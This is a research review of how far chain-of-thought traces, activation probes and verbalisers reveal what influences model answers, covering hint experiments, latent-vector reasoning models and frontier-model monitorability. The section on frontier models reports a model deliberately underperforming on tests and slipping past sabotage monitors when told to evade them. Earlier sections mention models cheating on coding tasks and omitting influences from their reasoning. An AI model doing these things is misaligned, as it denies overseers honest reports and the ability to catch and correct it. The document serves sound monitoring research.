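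Coincidence could explain part of it. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues found that answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases overall. If tool results influenced answers less than messages did, more of their matches would be coincidences, and the trace would not mention following the cue because the model had not followed it.

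In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models with the same influence presented in two ways. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to act on a detail and conceal that it had done so. In the implicit version, the prompt only included the detail, for instance a passing remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. A monitor based on GPT-5 was told which detail to look for and read the models' reasoning, or only summaries of it for the three Claude models. The table gives the share of changed answers or ratings in which the monitor detected the influence.

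| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with a system prompt to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, CVs, patients and poems | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard questions after examples with a pattern in the answer positions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a code library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

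An order to hide something is easy to detect because models discuss the order in their reasoning. Many tests of monitoring use such orders, so they may overstate how well monitoring works. The results in the last column are the most worrying for anyone who deploys a model, because they come from system prompts that a developer might write to reduce bias. On the everyday choices, the prompt barely reduced how often the passing remark changed the answer, but it removed most of the evidence of this influence from the trace.

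The coding result shows that written reasoning sometimes mentions implicit influences. It isn't clear why this task was so different, though choosing a library may make a model more likely to discuss everything the user said about the options.

### The case for reading the trace anyway

A monitor can work from an incomplete account of the model's reasons if the trace contains enough to predict the behaviour that matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises Guan and colleagues' work and describes 13 evaluations, of three types, in 24 environments. Some test whether a monitor can tell if a change to the prompt affected the answer, as in the hint experiment. Others use problems with few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the outcome, such as whether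 the model cheated on a coding task.

In almost every environment, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall much across two large reinforcement learning runs, and it rose in the early stages. Some newer models are harder to monitor, as the next section describes. One clear exception was Scruples, a test of sycophancy on which monitorability was very low.

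OpenAI also asked the model afterwards whether it had used the hint or done anything improper. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they had only the reply. This fits Young's comparison of reasoning with visible answers.

Hint experiments may underestimate how much a trace reveals about complicated misbehaviour, where the stakes are higher. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing any reasoning, but a long plan is hard to carry out that way because a network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass.

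Duzan and Stickland tested this argument by replacing a simple remark with a chain of facts. Where the prompt had said that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff, it now named the company that held the airline's licence, that company's contractor, and so on, with the links scattered through the text. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%. This supports the argument, but the monitor still missed about half of the influenced answers. Stronger models also needed longer chains. Six links were enough to stop most models from connecting the facts without written reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. In an earlier experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, unmentioned influences disappeared entirely when acting on them required multi-step arithmetic.

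The average for OpenAI's evaluations may also be a poor guide to any particular use. Recent models got about 0.7 to 0.8 on that suite, using Guan and colleagues' score for monitors. Using the same score for their implicit influences, Duzan and Stickland got 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for hard questions and 0.81 for code libraries. Two of these are below the 0.25 that a coin toss would get, because the monitor missed nearly everything.

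The evaluations most directly relevant to misbehaviour have a different weakness, which is that their labels may be wrong. Some tasks in OpenAI's coding tests set program length limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet without cheating. One task allowed 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. The evaluation would count that program as cheating and penalise a monitor that correctly judged it honest.

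### Probes against a text monitor

The activations may still contain an influence that the trace omits. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with four sets of multiple-choice questions and three kinds of hint. They hinted at each option in turn. They called an answer that matched the hint "motivated" if the model had chosen a different option without the hint, and "aligned" if it had chosen the same one. The task was to tell these two cases apart.

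Their probe was a Recursive Feature Machine, which classifies an activation by its similarity to labelled examples. For two activations h and h′, the similarity is

exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀ M (h − h′)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M starts out neutral, and training repeatedly adjusts it to give more weight to the directions that most affect the prediction. The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, which received the hinted question, the full trace and the answer, along with an explanation of the hint, and returned a score from 0 to 1.

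A probe on the last layer just before the trace began had about the same AUC as the monitor after it read the whole trace. A probe at the end of the trace did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested the early probe on a harder task, with no monitor for comparison. It had to distinguish answers that the hint would change from all others, including those where the model would resist the hint. Average AUCs were between 0.65 and 0.82. The activations therefore give some indication of the hint's effect before the model writes anything, which fits the earlier finding that the answer is often readable at that point.

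The comparison with the monitor favours the probe, though. The probe had separate labelled training data for each combination of model, question set and kind of hint, from up to 3,200 questions with each option hinted in turn, while the monitor had only instructions. The monitor was also a small model, and OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when they are larger and reason more. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin had removed traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which would be the easiest for a text monitor. That is reasonable for testing whether activations add anything when the text doesn't mention the hint, but it can't show whether the probe or the text monitor would do better on ordinary traces.

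A more basic problem is that a detector can do well on this task without detecting rationalisation. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and is equally likely to follow a hint towards any other option. Then the hinted option is wrong in 20% of the aligned cases and in about 93% of the motivated ones. A rule that flags every wrong answer would have an AUC of (0.93 + 0.80)/2 = 0.87 without using the trace or the activations. The probe may have learned something similar, such as whether the hinted option is the one the model considers correct. That information would still be useful, but a stronger text monitor could get much of it by solving the question. A fair test would compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels and with a large reasoning model used as a monitor, and would report results separately for right and wrong answers.

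Angdembay and colleagues come closer to such a test by analysing right and wrong answers separately, using traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. GPT-4o-mini, judging the text, reached an AUC of 0.83 on right answers but only 0.68 on wrong ones. A linear probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 0.67 on held-out traces with wrong answers. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two was modestly better than the judge alone. This is the better evidence that activations can add something to the text, although it comes from 144 traces of one model. They found no reliable signal with the corresponding probe for a Qwen model.

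### What the activations leave out in turn

A probe detects only what its training examples have in common, which may not be what the researcher intended. In the experiment with hints towards the right answer, the faithful traces came from problems the model had solved without help, and the unfaithful ones from problems it had failed. Angdembay and colleagues' probes separated the two with AUCs of 0.75 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. But probes given only the question reached 0.65 and 0.66, so part of what the first probes detected was probably the difficulty of the problem.

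They also made unfaithful traces more directly, by giving a model the right answer and telling it to write a justification. Probes could detect these traces in all seven models tested. But the Llama probe had an average AUC over layers of 0.43 on wrong answers that people had labelled, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on Llama's hinted traces did better, at 0.62, but the Qwen version got 0.48. Even among the human-labelled traces, a probe trained on wrong answers didn't work reliably on right ones. So if a probe trained on staged rationalisations finds nothing in real traffic, that is little evidence that the traffic contains no unfaithful reasoning.

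A verbaliser can describe a subject that nobody chose in advance, as it did when a model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. But its descriptions may be invented, and a probe outputs only a number. In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's examples, Qwen switched from A to B after a hint in the metadata and defended B without mentioning the hint. The monitor did not detect the influence, while the probe gave a score of 0.954. That score is a good reason to rerun the question without the metadata, but it provides no argument to check.

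The same would be true of the team problem. An observer might suspect from a high score that something other than the arithmetic had led the model to 9, but would still have to read the trace to find out that the model had added 2 people in total instead of 2 for each of the 7 members.

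## Reasoning that leaves no text

Only the activations can show how a model reached an answer if it answered immediately or if its designers replaced the written steps with vectors. Researchers have studied both cases, mostly in small models, while the largest commercial models have become better at reasoning without text.

### Verbalisers on problems solved in one pass

In 2026, researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 900 competition problems, about 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. The models had to answer immediately. The prompt included ten worked examples and stated each problem five times, which raises accuracy a little. The researchers took an activation at the last token before the answer, from about two-thirds of the way through the network, and used each model's published natural language autoencoder (NLA)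 to describe it. Language models then graded the descriptions.

The researchers concluded that the descriptions "possibly, but definitely not reliably" recover the hidden reasoning. Gemma solved only 15% of all the problems and Llama 18%, so the table covers the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. Qwen's descriptions were nearly useless.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
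|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points. The description mentioned the formula, an intermediate value and the final answer, along with some noise.

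The descriptions were least informative about wrong answers, which an observer would most want explained. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers over the full set, and only two descriptions pointed convincingly to the mistake. One suggested that Gemma was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime" or "Carmichael" number, which was the number it gave, but Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with a vector made from the difference between the two versions, Gemma answered correctly. Vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time, which weakens the evidence that the described mistake caused the wrong answer.

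The NLAs may be too imprecise for this job. The researchers wrote versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. For all three NLAs, the rebuilt activations were further from the real ones than the average activation was, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the differences between versions, so its descriptions were noisy but contained some information about the numbers.

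### Fluent accounts of reasoning that did not happen

An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, produced reasoning that looked much better. When the researchers gave an oracle for Qwen3 8B the activations over the problem text, it reliably wrote a clear solution ending in the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself. Without those activations, it sometimes wrote a fluent solution to a problem it had made up.

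NLAs could be doing something similar. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented descriptions gave as good a reconstruction as the real one, though a single invented description usually did worse. Picking the best of ten gives Sonnet an advantage, but the result fits the earlier finding that a good reconstruction doesn't mean the description is true.

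These models may also have done little step-by-step reasoning in a single pass, leaving nothing to find. A better test would use problems where patching has already shown that the model computes and uses an intermediate value, then check whether the description contains that value. Stronger models would be more suitable, since a lens revealed the numbers 21 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic even though the model had not written them.

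### Models that reason in vectors

An ordinary model draws a token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Two experimental designs, Coconut and CODI, skip the token. With L for the last layer and the notation used earlier, the next input in Coconut is

h(0,t+1) = h(L,t),

so the last hidden state goes straight back in at the bottom of the network. CODI first passes it through a small trained network g:

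h(0,t+1) = g(h(L,t)).

A marker starts this mode, the model runs a fixed number of latent steps (six in most of the experiments below), and a second marker returns it to ordinary text for the answer. Replaying the finished text can't reproduce the latent steps' activations, so a researcher has to save them as the model runs or run those steps again.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and training replaces them with latent steps in stages. CODI trains one network to solve problems with either written or latent steps. It also trains the network's activations just before the answer in latent mode to be closer to those in written mode. Learning from written solutions may make the latent steps unusually easy to read. A model that learned latent reasoning by trial and error, without written solutions to imitate, might represent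 its steps quite differently.

### Whether the model needs the latent steps

Coconut's results on ProsQA, the route-planning test, seemed to show that vectors allow a kind of search that text doesn't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reproduced the advantage with a small GPT-2 model. It got 98.0% right with Coconut, 74.2% with written steps and 76.0% when trained to answer immediately. One explanation was that each vector can hold several possible routes, which lets the model explore them in parallel.

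They then cut the latent reasoning short after zero to five steps and forced an answer. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the set of formal logic problems, the models rarely needed any latent steps to give the same answer as with all six. Models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

The latent models' advantage seems to come from training on written solutions, which the immediate-answer models never received. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in any of the three modes, Coconut did no better with latent steps than without them on the two logic sets, and CODI's results with and without them were within 0.4 percentage points. The model might still search, but it could do so while reading the question, without using the latent steps.

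In arithmetic, by contrast, every model tested on an enlarged version of GSM8K needed at least some of its latent steps. In a separate experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, also trained to answer in all three modes, got 36.7% of GSM8K questions right with no reasoning, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written ones. Latent steps gave a modest gain, and it makes sense to check for such a gain before trying to interpret them.

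### Decoding and patching the latent steps

For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output layer to each latent vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. A program then worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers in each step of a known correct solution appeared before that step's result. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The subtotals, 30 and 40, and the total, 70, each ranked first at one of the latent vectors, in that order.

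When the models answered correctly, the program found a complete correct solution in at most 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the rules of the search. Seven vectors with ten tokens each give 70 chances to find a number, so some matches could be accidental. As a control, the program ran the same search for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps.

Another method doesn't require knowing the solution. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the question, and checks whether the decoded tokens change as they would if the model were using that step. The method found a verified solution for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Failure to find one therefore suggests that the answer may be wrong, but does little to help an observer work out why.

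The team problem follows a template from the separate Llama experiment, which used a CODI model. If a team has 3 members, adds 4 recruits, and then adds 2 more people for each member, the model's third latent vector would typically contain 7 and its fifth would typically contain 14. The final total, 21, would not appear in the latent vectors because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

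Patching showed that the model uses these two vectors. Replacing either with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with different values lowered it. Changing the value in the fifth vector made the model give the answer implied by the new value in a minority of cases, but far more often than a random vector did. The question itself still implied the original answer.

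The researchers removed that competing source by averaging the question's activations across versions of the question with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values didn't help. The model was evidently using the numbers in the vectors and little else from them.

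### When the intermediate steps disappear

Longer calculations are harder to follow. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task where each result depends on the one before:

s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1 (mod 50), with s_1 = x_1.

For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 13 × 2 + 1 = 27. The lens and probes found every intermediate result with two or three such operations, but reliably found only the last one or two with four or more.

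The readout may have worked correctly even though it found no intermediate results. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so after that step the model can discard the original number. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different numbers different, and the answer continues to depend on every earlier input. On these harder versions, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became faint or unreadable. A log without intermediate results can therefore mean that the model compressed the calculation or failed to carry it out.

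Liang and Pan's patching experiments also show that a value can be readable at a step without the answer depending on it there. In the two-operation task, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps. After changing the second input, they restored activations from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the marker before the latent steps recovered the original answer in every case. Restoring the first latent step did so in about 80% of cases, and restoring the second did so in about 70% when they patched the earlier layers. Restoring any later step had no effect. However, when they let the answer draw on only one of these positions, any of the first four latent steps was enough for most answers. The model seems to keep several copies of the result, so patching one copy can fail to reveal its role.

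### Monitoring latent and written reasoning

A text monitor can read only a latent model's answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured how much this affects a monitor's ability to detect whether a hint changed the answer. They compared four models: one that answers at once, one that writes its steps, CODI, and SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with an extra network trained to turn each latent step back into text. All four were versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, further fine-tuned to follow hints readily.

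The most consistent monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer's tokens. It worked about as well whether the model had reasoned in words, in vectors or not at all. On arithmetic, a monitor that read the written steps could match the probe, because a model that followed the hint often wrote a calculation leading to one number and then gave another as its answer. Fine-tuned monitors that read text decoded from the latent steps also matched the probe on arithmetic. Both kinds of text were less useful on common-sense questions, where many explanations can support the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and what the monitor can access matter more than the form of the reasoning.

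The probe may have scored well just by recognising questions that were too hard for the model. The hint always gave the correct answer, and the fine-tuned models followed it more than 90% of the time, so it could change an answer only where the model would otherwise have been wrong. Comparing answers to the same question with and without the hint wouldn't remove this problem, but testing the probe on equally hard questions would. The written calculation that contradicts the model's answer is better evidence that a hint influenced it.

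### How far frontier models can go without writing

The largest commercial models still write their reasoning, but they need to do so for fewer problems. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that developing monitors that read activations is urgent, partly because of this improvement and partly because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

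OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. Most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitors. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

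The limit on such tasks has risen quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time at a length of probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide partly because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so fewer were hard enough to show its limit. The UK's AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes for mathematics, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

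Researchers disagree about the cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models which predict text better before fine-tuning (those with lower perplexity) can do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes increase this ability. They expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Astra also makes limited use of recurrent depth, running some layers more than once in a pass, which allows more computation before each token. OpenAI doesn't think recurrent depth explains the drop in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for general improvement alone to explain.

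In production, OpenAI still monitors its models through their text and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that read a model's whole record of work, including its chain of thought, and can alert people who can stop the model. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits the results on competition problems, although those came from much smaller models. Google's deployed probes are narrower, since they look for one kind of misuse and are trained on labelled examples.

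### What carries the reasoning?

If models can do part of their reasoning without text, it is unclear what the text contributes when they write it. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) distinguishes three views. The first is that the reasoning takes place mainly in a sequence of latent states, and the text is a partial report of it. The second is that the reasoning takes place in the written steps. The third is that extra tokens help mainly because they allow more computation, regardless of their content.

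Experiments with filler tokens support the extra-computation view. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of written reasoning when meaningless tokens replace the steps. Extra computation doesn't explain why steering a few particular features can improve a model's reasoning without adding tokens.

Observing reasoning through written steps works best when the system forces the answer to depend on them, such as when the model writes a formal solution and a separate program executes it. A wrong line then produces a wrong answer. In ordinary traces, the answer may not depend on the text, as the experiments with hints and deleted text showed.

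Wang favours latent states as a default assumption because probes can often predict an answer before the model writes it, and because interventions on activations change the reasoning. Wang acknowledges that many of the experiments behind this judgement didn't hold the amount of computation constant. Wang also cites the success of latent reasoning on search tasks, but this evidence now looks weaker because controls on ProsQA indicate that Coconut's advantage there came from training.

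Latent states and text are also hard to separate as explanations of a model's reasoning, because in an ordinary model a written word can affect later steps only through the activations computed from it. Patching every activation at every written position could override the words completely, whichever explanation was right. A fair experiment has to distinguish a result that was in the model's activations before it was written from the same result read back from the text.

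Such an experiment could use the team problem. The model has written "3 + 4 = 7" and still has to triple the total. Each change keeps the number of tokens the same, and the table lists the answer that a strict version of each view predicts.

| Change | Latent states | Written steps | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the written steps with dots | 21, if the model can do the sum without writing it | Usually wrong | 21 |
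| Change the written 7 to 8, leaving earlier activations alone | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Leave the written 7, but patch the earlier activations that hold the sum so that they hold 8 | 24 | 21 | 21 |

The dots alone can't distinguish latent states from extra computation, since both allow the model to compute the sum without writing out the steps. The third change can distinguish them, but it requires first finding the activations that hold the sum, and a failed patch might only mean that the model has another copy of the sum.

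With the second change, a reasoning model may correct the false statement that 3 + 4 is 8, so an answer of 21 could come from rereading the question. Counting runs with a written correction separately would help, although a model could also make the correction without writing it. Forcing an answer immediately after the changed number would leave less opportunity for this, but it would test a shorter piece of reasoning.

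Wang would give up the latent-state default if experiments that held computation equal repeatedly found that changing the text had more effect than changing the latent states, or that extra computation alone produced the same gains. The evidence so far suggests which explanation holds depends on the task. In ordinary chat models, a misleading trace often overturned an answer that a probe could already predict. In the CODI model, which had no text to read back, the numbers in two vectors served the same purpose as written steps.
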